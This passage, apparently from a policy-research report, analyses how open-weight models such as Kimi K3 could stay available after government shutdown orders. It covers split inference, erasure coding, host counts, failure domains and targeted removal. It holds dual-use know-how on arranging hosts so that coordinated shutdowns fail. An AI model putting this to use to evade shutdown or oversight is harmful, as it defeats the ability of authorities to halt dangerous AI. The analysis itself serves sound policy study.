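All this assumes that each host can hold the whole model, which is difficult for a small machine. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) presents Petals, a system that avoids this requirement by having each volunteer's machine hold a block of the model. A user's computer sends each request through a chain of these machines. The user's computer holds only the parts that turn text into numbers and back, which make up less than 3 per cent of the 176 billion weights in the model BLOOM.

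BLOOM and a similar model, OPT-175B, need more than 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. A machine with a single small GPU can still run such a model by keeping the weights in ordinary memory or on a disk and loading a few layers at a time. But every token passes through every layer, so the machine has to reload the entire model for each token. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that this takes 11 seconds per token for OPT-175B, even with ideal hardware.

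Petals keeps the weights in place and sends only intermediate results from one block to the next, about 24 kilobytes per token for a model of that size. It generated text roughly ten times as fast as the loading method.

OPT-175B has 96 layers. If eight hosts hold twelve layers each, each host needs about 44 gigabytes for the weights. If 96 hosts hold one layer each, each needs less than 4 gigabytes plus some working memory, so many home computers could take part.

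To work out the availability of a split model, start with one block. If r independent hosts each hold a replica of it, at least one replica survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r, as before. But the model needs all of its blocks. With B blocks, the probability that every one of them has a survivor is:

A = (1 − (1 − p)^r)^B

Suppose a model is split into eight blocks and each host has an even chance of surviving. With ten replicas of each block, any given block has a 99.9 per cent chance of being available, but the chance that all eight are available is only 99.2 per cent. Raising the whole model's availability to 99.9 per cent takes thirteen replicas of each block, or 104 hosts holding one block each. Ten hosts with complete copies would give the same availability.

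Much of that difference arises because part-hosts are smaller. The 104 part-hosts together hold thirteen copies of the model, so they need only 30 per cent more memory than the ten complete hosts. But the same hardware arranged as thirteen complete hosts would have about a one in 8,000 chance of losing the service, compared with about one in 1,000 when the model is split into eight blocks.

Splitting a model into more blocks increases the number of replicas each block needs, but slowly. If each host has an even chance of being lost, each doubling of the number of blocks adds about one replica per block. With one layer of OPT-175B per host, each layer would need seventeen replicas, for a total of 1,632 hosts.

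Splitting the model can still improve availability if it brings in enough people who could not otherwise take part. If only three operators can afford a complete host and each has an even chance of surviving, the model has an 87.5 per cent chance of staying available. If 200 owners of smaller machines instead each hosted one of eight blocks, spread evenly, there would be 25 replicas of each block, and independent losses would almost never remove all the replicas of any block. The model would still become unavailable if every replica of any one block were lost.

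That matters most when losses are not random. To interrupt a service run by ten complete hosts, someone would have to stop all ten. They could interrupt the split service by stopping the thirteen part-hosts that held one block, an eighth of the total, if they knew which ones those were. The service would resume once somebody loaded that block again.

Losing a part-host can also disrupt an answer in progress, because the host's intermediate results for earlier tokens are lost with it. In Petals, the user's machine therefore keeps a record of what it sent to each block. If a host drops out, that machine finds another host with the same block and resends the record so that the new host can rebuild the lost results. This works only while another replica of the block exists. Borzunov and colleagues think something like this is necessary for models with more than 50 billion weights, since many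 unreliable machines are unlikely to process a long text without at least one failure.

Splitting a model across distant hosts also makes it slower. Data centres often speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) reports that this method can be slower than ordinary decoding when the model is split across the internet, because sending the proposed tokens adds so much traffic. The paper proposes better ways to place layers and schedule work among distant GPUs, which may reduce the slowdown.

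Kakkad and colleagues also warn against assuming that one model divided among several machines will work efficiently over ordinary internet connections. They distinguish this from sending whole requests to separate machines, and most of their economic case is for whole requests. If they are right, people who can run complete copies will usually do so, and splitting will mainly appeal to those who have no other way to run a large model.

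### Keeping only the file

People who only want to keep the file can use erasure coding, which turns it into n fragments, any m of which are enough to rebuild it. Cook, Primmer and de Kwant (2013), in *Comparing cost and performance of replication and erasure coding*, observe that this method can protect data as well as whole copies do while using less extra storage.

A simple version splits a file into two halves, X and Y, and adds a third fragment, their sum X + Y. Anyone with X and X + Y can subtract to find Y. Any two fragments are therefore enough to recover the file, and the three together take up one and a half times the file's size. Two complete copies would also survive any single loss, but would take up twice the file's size.

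Larger codes use the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. The software treats the m pieces of the file as points on a curve, computes more points on the same curve, and stores them all. Any m of these points are enough to recover the curve and therefore the file.

The probability that the file survives comes from the same binomial formula as the service with k hosts, with m in place of k. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. If each storage machine has a 10 per cent chance of surviving and the file must survive with 99.9 per cent probability, storing whole copies would take 66 machines and 92 terabytes in total. If each machine instead stored a fragment one tenth the size of the file, and any ten fragments were enough to recover it, 220 machines would be needed, but each would store only 140 gigabytes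 and the total would be 31 terabytes. If each machine had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, 38 fragments would take up 5.3 terabytes, compared with 14 terabytes for ten whole copies.

The saving depends on storing enough fragments. If people could store only five copies' worth of data and each machine had a 10 per cent chance of surviving, five whole copies would have a 41 per cent chance of preserving the file. Fifty fragments of a tenth each would take up the same space, but ten are needed to rebuild the file and on average only five would survive, so the chance of rebuilding it would be about 2.5 per cent. Repairs are also less efficient, because with ordinary codes a machine has to read ten fragments, 1.4 terabytes in all, to replace one fragment of 140 gigabytes.

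If thousands of people already have complete copies of a model, nobody has to economise on storage for it to survive. Erasure coding could make a difference for a very large model that few people have downloaded, because a terabyte or more might be too much for each of them to keep.

Splitting the file into coded fragments doesn't help anyone run the model. A host can use a block as it is because a block is a set of complete layers, but it can't pass text through a coded fragment, which mixes numbers from different parts of the file. Hosts also can't run the fragments separately and recover the correct output afterwards, because some steps in a neural network don't preserve sums, so the output for X + Y is generally not the output for X plus the output for Y.

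Before the model can run, someone has to gather ten fragments, rebuild the file and load it into a host with enough fast memory, or into a chain of machines that each hold part of the model and have enough fast memory between them. The 220 storage machines could preserve the weights for years without being able to run the model.

### Where the numbers stop holding

The formulas for hosts, blocks and fragments all assume that hosts are lost independently. Components often share an environment, a load or a cause of failure, so Torrado uses the binomial formula as a benchmark and measures how far dependence moves a system away from it. Dependence can lower or raise availability. If one order determines whether all ten complete hosts survive or shut down together, with an even chance of either, availability falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent. For a chain of eight blocks with one host each, the same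 dependence would raise availability from 0.4 to 50 per cent.

Checking whether pairs of hosts fail together may not be enough to detect such effects. Torrado gives an example in which a dependence involving four components at once changes the system's reliability, even though every pair looks the same as before. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that reliability has to be measured for the service as a whole because it cannot be inferred from the number of machines.

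The formulas also require a known p, and nobody knows p for a shutdown that hasn't happened. Using a best guess overstates the chance that at least one host survives. Suppose p is equally likely to be 19 per cent or 1 per cent, depending on how determined governments turn out to be. The average is 10 per cent, and at that value the formula gives 66 hosts for a 99.9 per cent chance of a survivor. But if p is 1 per cent, 66 hosts have only about an even chance of leaving a survivor, which lowers the overall probability to 74 per cent. Raising it to 99.9 per cent would take 619 hosts. Most of the extra hosts are needed only in case p is 1 per cent, so the required number depends far more on the lowest plausible value of p than on the average.

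The calculations describe a single moment after the shutdown and leave out new hosts that replace the lost ones. Replacement can help a great deal, but Blake and Rodrigues argue in *High Availability, Scalable Storage, Dynamic Peer Networks* that maintaining redundancy takes substantial resources when a network's members keep changing.

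## How many machines can run models of different sizes

Every formula for availability starts from a number of hosts. For a real model, that number can't exceed the number of machines with enough fast memory to run it. Millions of home computers can probably run a small model, but very few machines outside data centres can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How much memory a model needs

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half a terabyte at 4 bits. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits and 7 gigabytes at 4 bits. Many gaming computers have a graphics card with 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory, so they can hold the 4-bit version of the smaller model but not the 16-bit version.

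Engineers call this rounding quantisation. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale factor for each. In a simple version, if a group's scale factor is 0.1, the software stores a weight of 0.337 as 3 and later reads it back as 0.3. The scale factors also take up space, and developers usually keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The published file of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, is therefore larger than the 1.4 terabytes that its 2.8 trillion weights would take up at exactly four bits. The cloud company Lambda gives its size as about 1.56 terabytes.

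The rounding errors are small, but they add up from layer to layer. Rounding a finished model to 8 bits usually reduces quality very little, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it somewhat more. Below 4 bits, quality tends to fall quickly. Developers can reduce the loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns to work despite it. According to Hyperstack, another cloud company, Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, starting at the stage where the model learns from example answers. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reports that the same method cut the size of an earlier trillion-weight Kimi model by nearly half, to about 594 gigabytes. Kimi K3's official release is the 4-bit file, so a small host loses no quality by using it.

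Rounding the weights is the main way to save memory, because keeping some of them on a disk slows the model down badly. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) puts the number at 16 of 896. Each token therefore uses only about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. That cuts the arithmetic to about a twenty-seventh, but all the experts have to stay in fast memory because the next token may need different ones.

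A host also needs working memory. The software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and these results take up more space as conversations get longer and more people use the host at once. In a test by vLLM (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 needed four GPUs at 8 bits and two at 4 bits. The 8-bit version often filled its working memory, so new requests had to queue. At 4 bits, the same requests took up only about a quarter of the working memory. Kimi K3 saves some of this memory because only 24 of its 93 layers store something for every token, while the other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size.

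According to vLLM, Kimi K3 barely fits on a DGX B300, an Nvidia machine with eight GPUs, and needs at least sixteen GPUs of the previous generation, the B200. Each B300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes after the weights are loaded. A B200-generation GPU has at most 192 gigabytes, so eight have at most 1.54 terabytes, slightly less than the weights alone need. AMD also makes an eight-GPU machine with as much memory as the DGX B300.

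Older machines can run Kimi-K3, but with difficulty. A user's report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a working host built from sixteen H200s, an earlier Nvidia GPU. The recipe in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses thirty-two H200s. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says that chips of that generation can barely serve the model.

These figures should also be close for K3.1 Pro. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot made it by training K3 further, and it has the same number of weights.

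Models with about a trillion weights are easier to host. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which tests a way to compress such models further, ran Kimi K2.5 on eight B200 GPUs.

| Number of weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Typical small host for the 4-bit version | Requests it can handle at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | Home computer with a 12 GB graphics card | One or a few |
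| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Home computer with a 16 or 24 GB graphics card | One or a few |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | One machine with eight B200s | About 64 |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Eight B300s or sixteen B200s | About 32 to 64 |

The last column is rough because the number of requests depends on their length and on how long people will wait. Lambda gave sixteen B200s 32 requests at a time, each with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 2,048. Each request got about nine tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, and a full answer took three and a half minutes. OpenZeka got about 28 tokens a second on a DGX B300 for each of 64 simultaneous requests, but with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens.

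Most users aren't waiting for an answer at any given moment, so a host can have many more users than simultaneous requests. If each user has a request running 5 per cent of the time during the busiest hour, 32 simultaneous requests correspond to about 640 users. The university with forty researchers in the earlier example would have plenty of spare capacity.

### What the SentinelLABS scan found

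The scan by SentinelLABS and Censys is the most detailed evidence on hosts of small models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and presumably some owners do this without realising what it means. The two companies searched for computers opened this way over 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts, in 130 countries and on 4,032 separately run networks.

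Most of the hosts appeared intermittently. SentinelLABS saw 36 per cent of them exactly once. About 13 per cent, or 23,000 hosts, appeared more than a hundred times each and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 capable and reliable hosts, which on average were up 87 per cent of the time and were actively running 1.8 models each.

So about 4,350 of these 5,000 hosts would be available at a typical moment. They don't all run the same model, but suppose 500 of them did, and a shutdown had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one independently. The chance that at least one survived would still be 99.3 per cent. Small models therefore have enough hosts that a shutdown would be very unlikely to stop them all, provided each host's survival is independent of the others'.

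The share of hosts on each kind of network depends on how the networks are classified. By type of network, 56 per cent of hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include home broadband. When SentinelLABS grouped the same hosts into broader tiers, giant cloud companies had 32 per cent, as did telecom and home networks. Between 16 and 19 per cent could not be classified. Hosts at small independent cloud companies tended to stay online and to have a model running. Those on telecom and home networks had more models stored but were less likely to be running one, so a count of hosts probably overstates how much homes contribute to availability.

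The hosts also cluster geographically. Virginia, where Amazon and others have many data centres, had 18 per cent of American hosts, and Beijing had 30 per cent of Chinese ones.

SentinelLABS found mostly small, 4-bit models. Four-bit formats made up 72 per cent of the quantisations it saw and 16-bit formats 19 per cent. One 4-bit format appeared on 48 per cent of hosts. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26 per cent of hosts, and the two smaller size bands were nearly as common. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families ranked first, second and third by every counting method SentinelLABS used. Qwen2 and Gemma2 date from 2024, which suggests that many owners keep running whatever they first installed.

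The total of 175,108 undercounts the machines that run small models and overcounts those the public could rely on. It leaves out machines that use Ollama's default setting, sit behind business firewalls or run different software. But it also includes every host the companies saw over almost ten months, so fewer were online on any one day, and a home computer whose internet address changed might be counted more than once. Owners who had opened their computers to the internet by mistake would presumably close them on finding out.

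The scan also provides very little information about the largest models, because hosts with enough memory to run them are likely to be behind a company's access controls, where a search for open Ollama installations would not find them.

In principle, owners of home computers could pool their computers' memory. Kryś and colleagues mention that Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers for medical research, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak. If each had 8 gigabytes of memory, the total would be enough for more than 1,400 copies of Kimi K3. But Kryś and colleagues caution that AI is a very different kind of work. For example, Kimi K3's layers average about 17 gigabytes, so an 8-gigabyte card can't hold even one.

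A complete copy would need a chain of 93 home computers with 24-gigabyte cards. If passing results from one computer to the next took 20 milliseconds, each token would take almost two seconds, and a 2,048-token answer would take over an hour. Few people would want to chat with a model this slow, but the chain could work on many answers at once, so it might suit large batches of work that isn't urgent.

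### How many companies host the largest models

OpenRouter listed 19 companies serving Kimi K3 in mid-November 2026, through 28 endpoints. The busiest endpoint handled 19.7 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used, and the four busiest handled 48.7 per cent. Twelve endpoints handled less than 1 per cent each. Of the 28 endpoints, 26 had been up more than 98 per cent of the time.

Other lists are shorter. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares eleven companies, including Amazon, Databricks, Together AI and Moonshot itself, and DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026) reproduces a 17 November version of that comparison with nine. Neither includes DeepInfra, which also hosts the model. The number of companies that sell access is therefore at least 19 and perhaps closer to thirty, excluding any that sell only in China. Artificial Analysis lists 15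 companies for Kimi K2.5, which has about a third as many weights, so size alone doesn't seem to keep companies from offering a model.

A customer whose provider closed could switch to another without losing much quality. Artificial Analysis ran the same three tests on each provider's version of Kimi K3, and the combined scores ranged from 95 to 101 per cent of the reference.

Capacity might be harder to replace. If the busiest endpoint on OpenRouter closed and its customers stayed with Kimi K3, the others would have to carry about 25 per cent more traffic. They could do this partly by slowing everyone down. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens a second per GPU when each user got 50 tokens a second, and 7,855 when each user got 30. That is an increase of 29 per cent, so hosts already running at full load could just about absorb the loss. If the four busiest endpoints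 closed, the others would have to carry almost twice as much traffic, and slowing down from 50 to 30 tokens a second would not be nearly enough. (These figures count the tokens in prompts as well as answers, so dividing them by a user's speed doesn't give the number of users.)

OpenRouter's shares cover only the traffic that goes through OpenRouter, so they exclude companies with their own contracts and people who use Moonshot's app.

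None of these lists shows who owns the machines. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes one small company that runs the model on pairs of eight-GPU machines at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Amazon also sells Kimi K3 directly, so two of the services depend on Amazon's machines. There is no public count of how many others rent from Amazon or from one another, so a shutdown of all nineteen companies' services may involve far fewer than nineteen separate targets.

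### Who owns the chips

The supply of suitable chips limits how many more companies could host these models. Barnett reports that most AI chips are in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Smuggled chips are hard to count because they leave no formal records, and governments may keep chips in military data centres they don't want inspected.

The concentration of chips in a few large data centres would help a government stop frontier training more than it would help it stop inference. Suppose the world had a million chips with as much memory as the B300, and 99 per cent of them were in large, well-known data centres. The other 10,000 would barely be enough to train one frontier model, but they would be enough for 1,250 hosts of Kimi K3.

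A machine with eight B300s is also cheap to rent for short periods. SemiAnalysis gives prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per GPU per hour, or $18 to $24 an hour for all eight, which is roughly $13,000 to $17,500 a month. A small company or a moderately successful criminal group could afford that. But the cloud company that owns the machine could switch it off, and buying one costs far more.

### When a few GPUs are enough

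Kimi K3 can run on a few GPUs, as Barnett argues, but Kryś and colleagues are right that large-scale use needs central clusters.

If one in a hundred of the hypothetical five million daily users has a request running at the busiest moment, the service must handle 50,000 requests at once. It would need about 780 machines, with 6,250 GPUs in total, at OpenZeka's 64 requests per machine. It would need 25,000 of the older GPUs at Lambda's 32 requests per sixteen GPUs. Renting the 6,250 newer GPUs would cost at least $10 million a month at SemiAnalysis' prices, which volunteers and most companies are unlikely to pay.

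Large clusters also run the model more efficiently. A GPU has to read an expert's weights from memory before using them, and one read can serve every token that needs that expert at that step. With 32 requests at once, each expert in one of Kimi K3's layers processes an average of about half a token per step (32 × 16 ÷ 896), so tokens rarely share a read. With 4,096 requests, the average is about 73 tokens. The GPUs need very fast connections between them to benefit from this sharing, which is why Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) calls that recommendation a footnote, and it is clearly not a minimum, since eight GPUs can run the model.

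SemiAnalysis measured the effect on Kimi K2.5. A setup with B200s handled about 4,000 tokens a second per GPU and saturated at around 64 simultaneous requests. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs as if they were in one machine, handled 12,500 tokens a second per GPU with 2,048 to 4,096 simultaneous requests. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that rack-sized systems can serve more AI agents with the same power.

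At that rate, about 13 to 25 racks running Kimi K2.5 could handle the 50,000 requests, and they would fit in one building. A government could find such a building easily enough, but if the building were in a country that refused to cooperate, one operator could in principle serve all five million people.

For a small group, Barnett's claim holds even for the largest open-weight models. It may also hold for more ambitious uses than the word "few" suggests, because the users can be programs. At the speed Lambda measured, one surviving host produces about 26 million tokens a day, or 12,600 answers of 2,048 tokens. Someone could use that output to do a great deal of searching for software flaws around the clock.

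Central clusters are least necessary for models of 14 or even 30 billion weights, because a million people can each run one on their own computer without an operator. Offering such a model to people who have only a phone or an old laptop would still require a data centre. Closing the hosted services would affect many casual users, but anyone with a gaming computer could keep running the models.

Kimi K2.5 can run on a single eight-GPU machine of the previous generation, so more universities and medium-sized companies could host it, but it is still far too big for a home graphics card.

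### How falling costs change this

Smaller machines have become able to run more capable models. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, one point behind open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights (Willison 2026). Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, according to DeepInfra. At 4 bits, the Qwen model needs less than a hundredth of the memory of Kimi K3 and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

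Similar scores on one index don't show that the models are interchangeable. Small models usually know fewer facts, and an average could hide a large gap in the abilities a government is worried about. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, goes further and says that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on a single GPU can do most of the coding and reasoning work that teams use Kimi K2.6 for, at an eighth of the hardware cost. That is a vendor's estimate about ordinary business tasks, and it is probably weak evidence about cyberattacks.

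Costs are also falling for the large models. vLLM used speculative decoding to raise Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same sixteen GPUs. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than it did for K3. One new generation of chips cut the number of GPUs needed to host Kimi K3 from sixteen to eight. These changes let fewer machines handle the same traffic, so a public service could keep running with fewer hosts.

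Meanwhile, the largest open-weight models have grown. Kimi K2 Thinking had a trillion weights, and its successors K3 and K3.1 Pro have 2.8 trillion. If both trends continue, the strongest open-weight model will stay in data centres, where governments have some control over it, while people run models at home that are about as capable as its predecessors.

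## Shutdowns that remove many hosts together

If the strongest open-weight models stay in data centres, many of their hosts will rent from the same cloud company, and one order to that company could stop hundreds of them at once. A thousand hosts that share a provider can therefore be easier to shut down than ten that use different providers.

### The ceiling on availability

Suppose a model's hosts fall into g failure domains, and a shutdown removes each domain whole with probability q, independently of the others. It removes all of them with probability q multiplied by itself g times. Nobody can get an answer after that, however many hosts there were, so availability has a ceiling:

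A ≤ 1 − q^g

If 1,000 hosts rent their machines from three cloud companies, and each company has an even chance of switching off all of its hosts, the model's availability is at most 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5 per cent. Each host on its own has an even chance of surviving, so wrongly treating the hosts as independent would put the chance of losing all of them at about one in 10^301, and the model's availability at almost exactly 100 per cent.

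Nine hosts would give nearly the same availability as the thousand. If each company had three of them, and each host worked 90 per cent of the time when its company had not shut it down, availability would be 87.46 per cent. The other 991 hosts would let many more people use the model at once, but would raise availability by only 0.04 percentage points.

The upper limit on availability rises with the number of domains. Raising it to 99.9 per cent takes ten domains at q = 0.5 and 66 at q = 0.9, the same numbers as for independent hosts. In the earlier calculation, an order with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of thirty independent companies left a 96 per cent chance that at least one would keep serving Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the thirty rent all their machines from four cloud companies, and an order has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of those four, that chance is at most 34 per cent.

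Shutdowns that remove many hosts together reduce availability even more for services that need a lot of capacity. Suppose a service needs 400 of its 1,000 hosts to carry its traffic. If each host had an independent even chance of surviving, about 500 would survive, which would almost certainly be enough. If the hosts were split equally among three domains, each with an even chance of surviving, at least two domains would have to survive, and the chance of that is only 50 per cent.

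As with unequal hosts, a single domain that no order can reach removes the ceiling on availability, at least for a service that needs only one host. But domains, like hosts, may not be independent of one another. If there is a 20 per cent chance that governments agree on one order covering every domain, availability can't exceed 80 per cent, however many domains there are.

### When someone chooses the targets

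A government that knows who the hosts are can choose which ones to remove, so the relevant number is f, the number of removals a deployment can survive in the worst case.

If each host holds a complete copy of the model and k hosts must remain after any f removals, the deployment needs f + k hosts. When the hosts are equal, choosing which ones to remove does no extra damage, because each removal reduces the service by the same amount.

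A split model stops if it loses every replica of any one block, so it needs f + 1 replicas of each block to survive the removal of any f hosts. The earlier example of 104 hosts, with thirteen replicas of each of eight blocks, can therefore survive the removal of any twelve hosts.

Thirteen complete hosts, which need the same total memory for the weights, would also survive any twelve removals and no more. The 104 hosts are no harder to stop, despite being eight times as many, if whoever is stopping them can find out which host holds which block. That is probably not difficult in an open network, since users' machines need the same information to send requests.

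One order can remove every host in a domain, so the same rules apply with losses counted in domains instead of hosts. For complete copies, k hosts must remain after the f largest domains are removed. If one host is enough, this requires hosts in f + 1 domains. A split model needs replicas of each block in f + 1 domains. A model on the thousand hosts at three cloud companies stays available after any two orders but not after three, while four hosts at four unconnected companies are enough to keep it available after any three. If all thirteen replicas of one block are at the same company, a single order stops the split model.

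A split model can be less likely to survive when its hosts span more domains. If three domains each hold all eight blocks and each domain has an even chance of surviving, the ceiling is again 87.5 per cent. If each block instead has its own three domains, for a total of 24, each block has an 87.5 per cent chance of surviving. The model needs all eight blocks, so its chance of surviving is only 34 per cent.

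The number of orders also depends on whether the coordinator sends them to the thirty companies or to the owners of the machines they use. If 27 of the companies rented from the four cloud companies and the other three owned their machines, seven orders would be enough, four to the cloud companies and three to the companies with their own machines.

The best-known study of random and targeted removal is *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* by Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000). They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, which they call scale-free, most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had a great many. They removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

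Randomly removing 5 per cent of the nodes in the scale-free network did not change these distances. Removing the most connected 5 per cent doubled them, and removing about 18 per cent in this way broke the network into small pieces. The more even network broke up after losing about 28 per cent of its nodes, with no substantial difference between random and targeted removal.

Albert and colleagues then repeated the test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each one a separately run network. Removing a random 2.5 per cent of the nodes did not change the distances between those that remained, but removing the most connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled them. The map broke into disconnected pieces when about 3 per cent of the nodes were removed, starting with the most connected. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up in the same way at 6.7 per cent.

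Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argue against the view that a few hubs hold the internet together. They examined routers, the machines that pass traffic along, with Abilene, an American academic network, as their main example. Its core was a mesh of fast routers in eleven cities, and each router had few links. Routers with many links were at the edge, where they connected local users, and removing one would have only local effects.

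Doyle and colleagues also drew several networks that matched exactly in how many links each node had but differed in which nodes were linked. One modelled on Abilene could carry more than a hundred times as much traffic as one built around central hubs. A node's number of links therefore doesn't show how much damage its removal would do. This objection is strongest for routers, but Albert and colleagues had mapped connections between whole networks, so it doesn't settle what removing nodes from that map would do.

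The thresholds of 3 or 18 per cent don't apply to hosts with complete copies of a model, because those hosts don't need to reach one another. If 90 per cent of them stopped, the rest could still answer requests. But the general point about unequal nodes still applies. The four busiest of Kimi K3's 28 endpoints on OpenRouter handled almost half of the tokens, whereas four picked at random would handle 14 per cent on average. Doyle and colleagues' warning is also relevant. A busy endpoint may be easy to replace if others have spare capacity, but the router in front of them may be hard to replace.

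### What hosts have in common

Hosts also share dependencies other than cloud companies. Losing some dependencies can stop hosts that are already running, while losing others mainly makes it harder to start new ones.

| Shared dependency | If it fails or refuses service: running hosts | New hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Stop when the company switches off their machines | Need machines from somewhere else |
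| Country | Stop if operators obey an order or police seize the machines | Can't start there lawfully |
| Network | Keep running, but users can't reach them; a split model stops if its hosts can't reach one another | Can't download the weights or receive requests |
| Model repository | Carry on with the copy they have | Need the weights from another source |
| Directory of hosts, or router | Keep running, but users who don't know their addresses can't find them | Have trouble attracting users |
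| Payment | Keep running until operators run out of money or patience | Have less reason to start |
| Common software | Stop if a fault or an attack disables it; carry on if its developer merely withdraws it | May have the same fault, or need another program |

A repository such as Hugging Face is the clearest case of a dependency that affects mainly new hosts, but losing it can also affect hosts that are already running. If the repository shut down, a company that rents machines by the hour and downloads the weights each time it starts one would soon be in the same position as a new host.

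Directories and payment matter more for public services than for private ones. The university with forty researchers doesn't need a router to find its own cluster or customers to pay for it. A volunteer network that lost its directory and payments could still have every machine running but almost no users.

Kakkad and colleagues warn that a service spread over many machines can still depend on a common control system, on one company to check users' identities, or on DNS, the system that turns names into numerical addresses. They add that spreading machines out also creates problems, such as extra network links and a mixture of software versions. Hosts in twenty countries still share a failure domain if every request has to pass the same login check.

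q will also differ greatly between kinds of machine. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. They see no technological obstacle to monitoring AI in data centres, but judge that monitoring consumer computers still lacks even working prototypes. This difference makes it easier for authorities to shut down a model that needs eight B300s. If a model fits on a gaming card, a count of cloud companies leaves out most of its possible hosts.

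### How storage systems fail together

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how hosts of open-weight models fail together. The closest evidence comes from work on storing files across many machines, where several machines may be lost at once.

*Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) studied a year of failures in tens of Google's storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. About 37 per cent of failures came in bursts, in which each machine failed within two minutes of the one before. In 97 per cent of the bursts that hit ten or more machines, at least two were on the same rack, which usually means they shared a power supply or a network switch. An individual machine failed about once every four months, and a whole rack about once every ten years.

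Keeping pieces of the same data on different racks typically tripled the average time before the data became unavailable, according to a blog's summary of *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*. Ford and colleagues found that planned reboots at Google caused about six times as much downtime as unplanned ones. All these machines belonged to one company, which wanted them to stay up.

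Google knew which machines were on which rack. In *Surviving Internet Catastrophes*, Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues (2005) asked how useful such knowledge is when the common weakness is software. A computer worm usually exploits one program or operating system, so they proposed spreading copies of data across machines so that no program or operating system runs on all of them. A Windows machine, for example, might keep its backup on a Linux machine that runs different network services.

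Researchers scanned 2,963 computers at the University of California, San Diego, 54 per cent of which ran Windows, and simulated storing copies of data on machines chosen to avoid a shared weakness. Groups averaging fewer than three machines, including the one with the original data, were almost always enough. Groups picked at random needed nine machines to do as well.

Junqueira and colleagues also ran a small live test on 63 machines across the internet, 38 of which they labelled as Windows machines. They made all 38 lose their data at once, and every one recovered it from a backup elsewhere. The test used only five megabytes per machine, so it checked where the copies were but not how well the system could move large files.

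The method Junqueira and colleagues propose puts a heavy load on unusual machines. In one simulation without a limit, a single machine was in the backup groups of 284 computers, so they capped the number of computers each machine could serve. A model's remaining hosts could be overloaded in the same way. If three big cloud companies stopped hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro, their customers would all turn to the few hosts elsewhere, which might be safe from the shutdown order but far too small for the traffic. Junqueira and colleagues also acknowledge that their backup program is a weakness shared by every machine that runs it.

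Haeberlen, Mislove and Druschel (2005) doubt that anyone can list in advance every weakness that machines share. Two operating systems might contain the same old code, for instance, and nobody would notice until an attacker used it. Their storage system, Glacier, therefore relies only on an assumed upper limit on the share of machines that a single disaster will destroy. It cuts each file into coded fragments and scatters them across machines more or less at random.

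Because Glacier places fragments at random, each fragment's survival is nearly independent of the others' once the size of the disaster is known, so the ordinary binomial formula applies. If a disaster destroys 60 per cent of the machines, each fragment has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving. For a 99.9999 per cent chance of recovering a file in that case, Glacier makes 48 fragments, any five of which are enough. With overheads, this takes about eleven times the file's size in storage. To survive the loss of 85 per cent of the machines, it needs 149 fragments and about thirty times the file's size.

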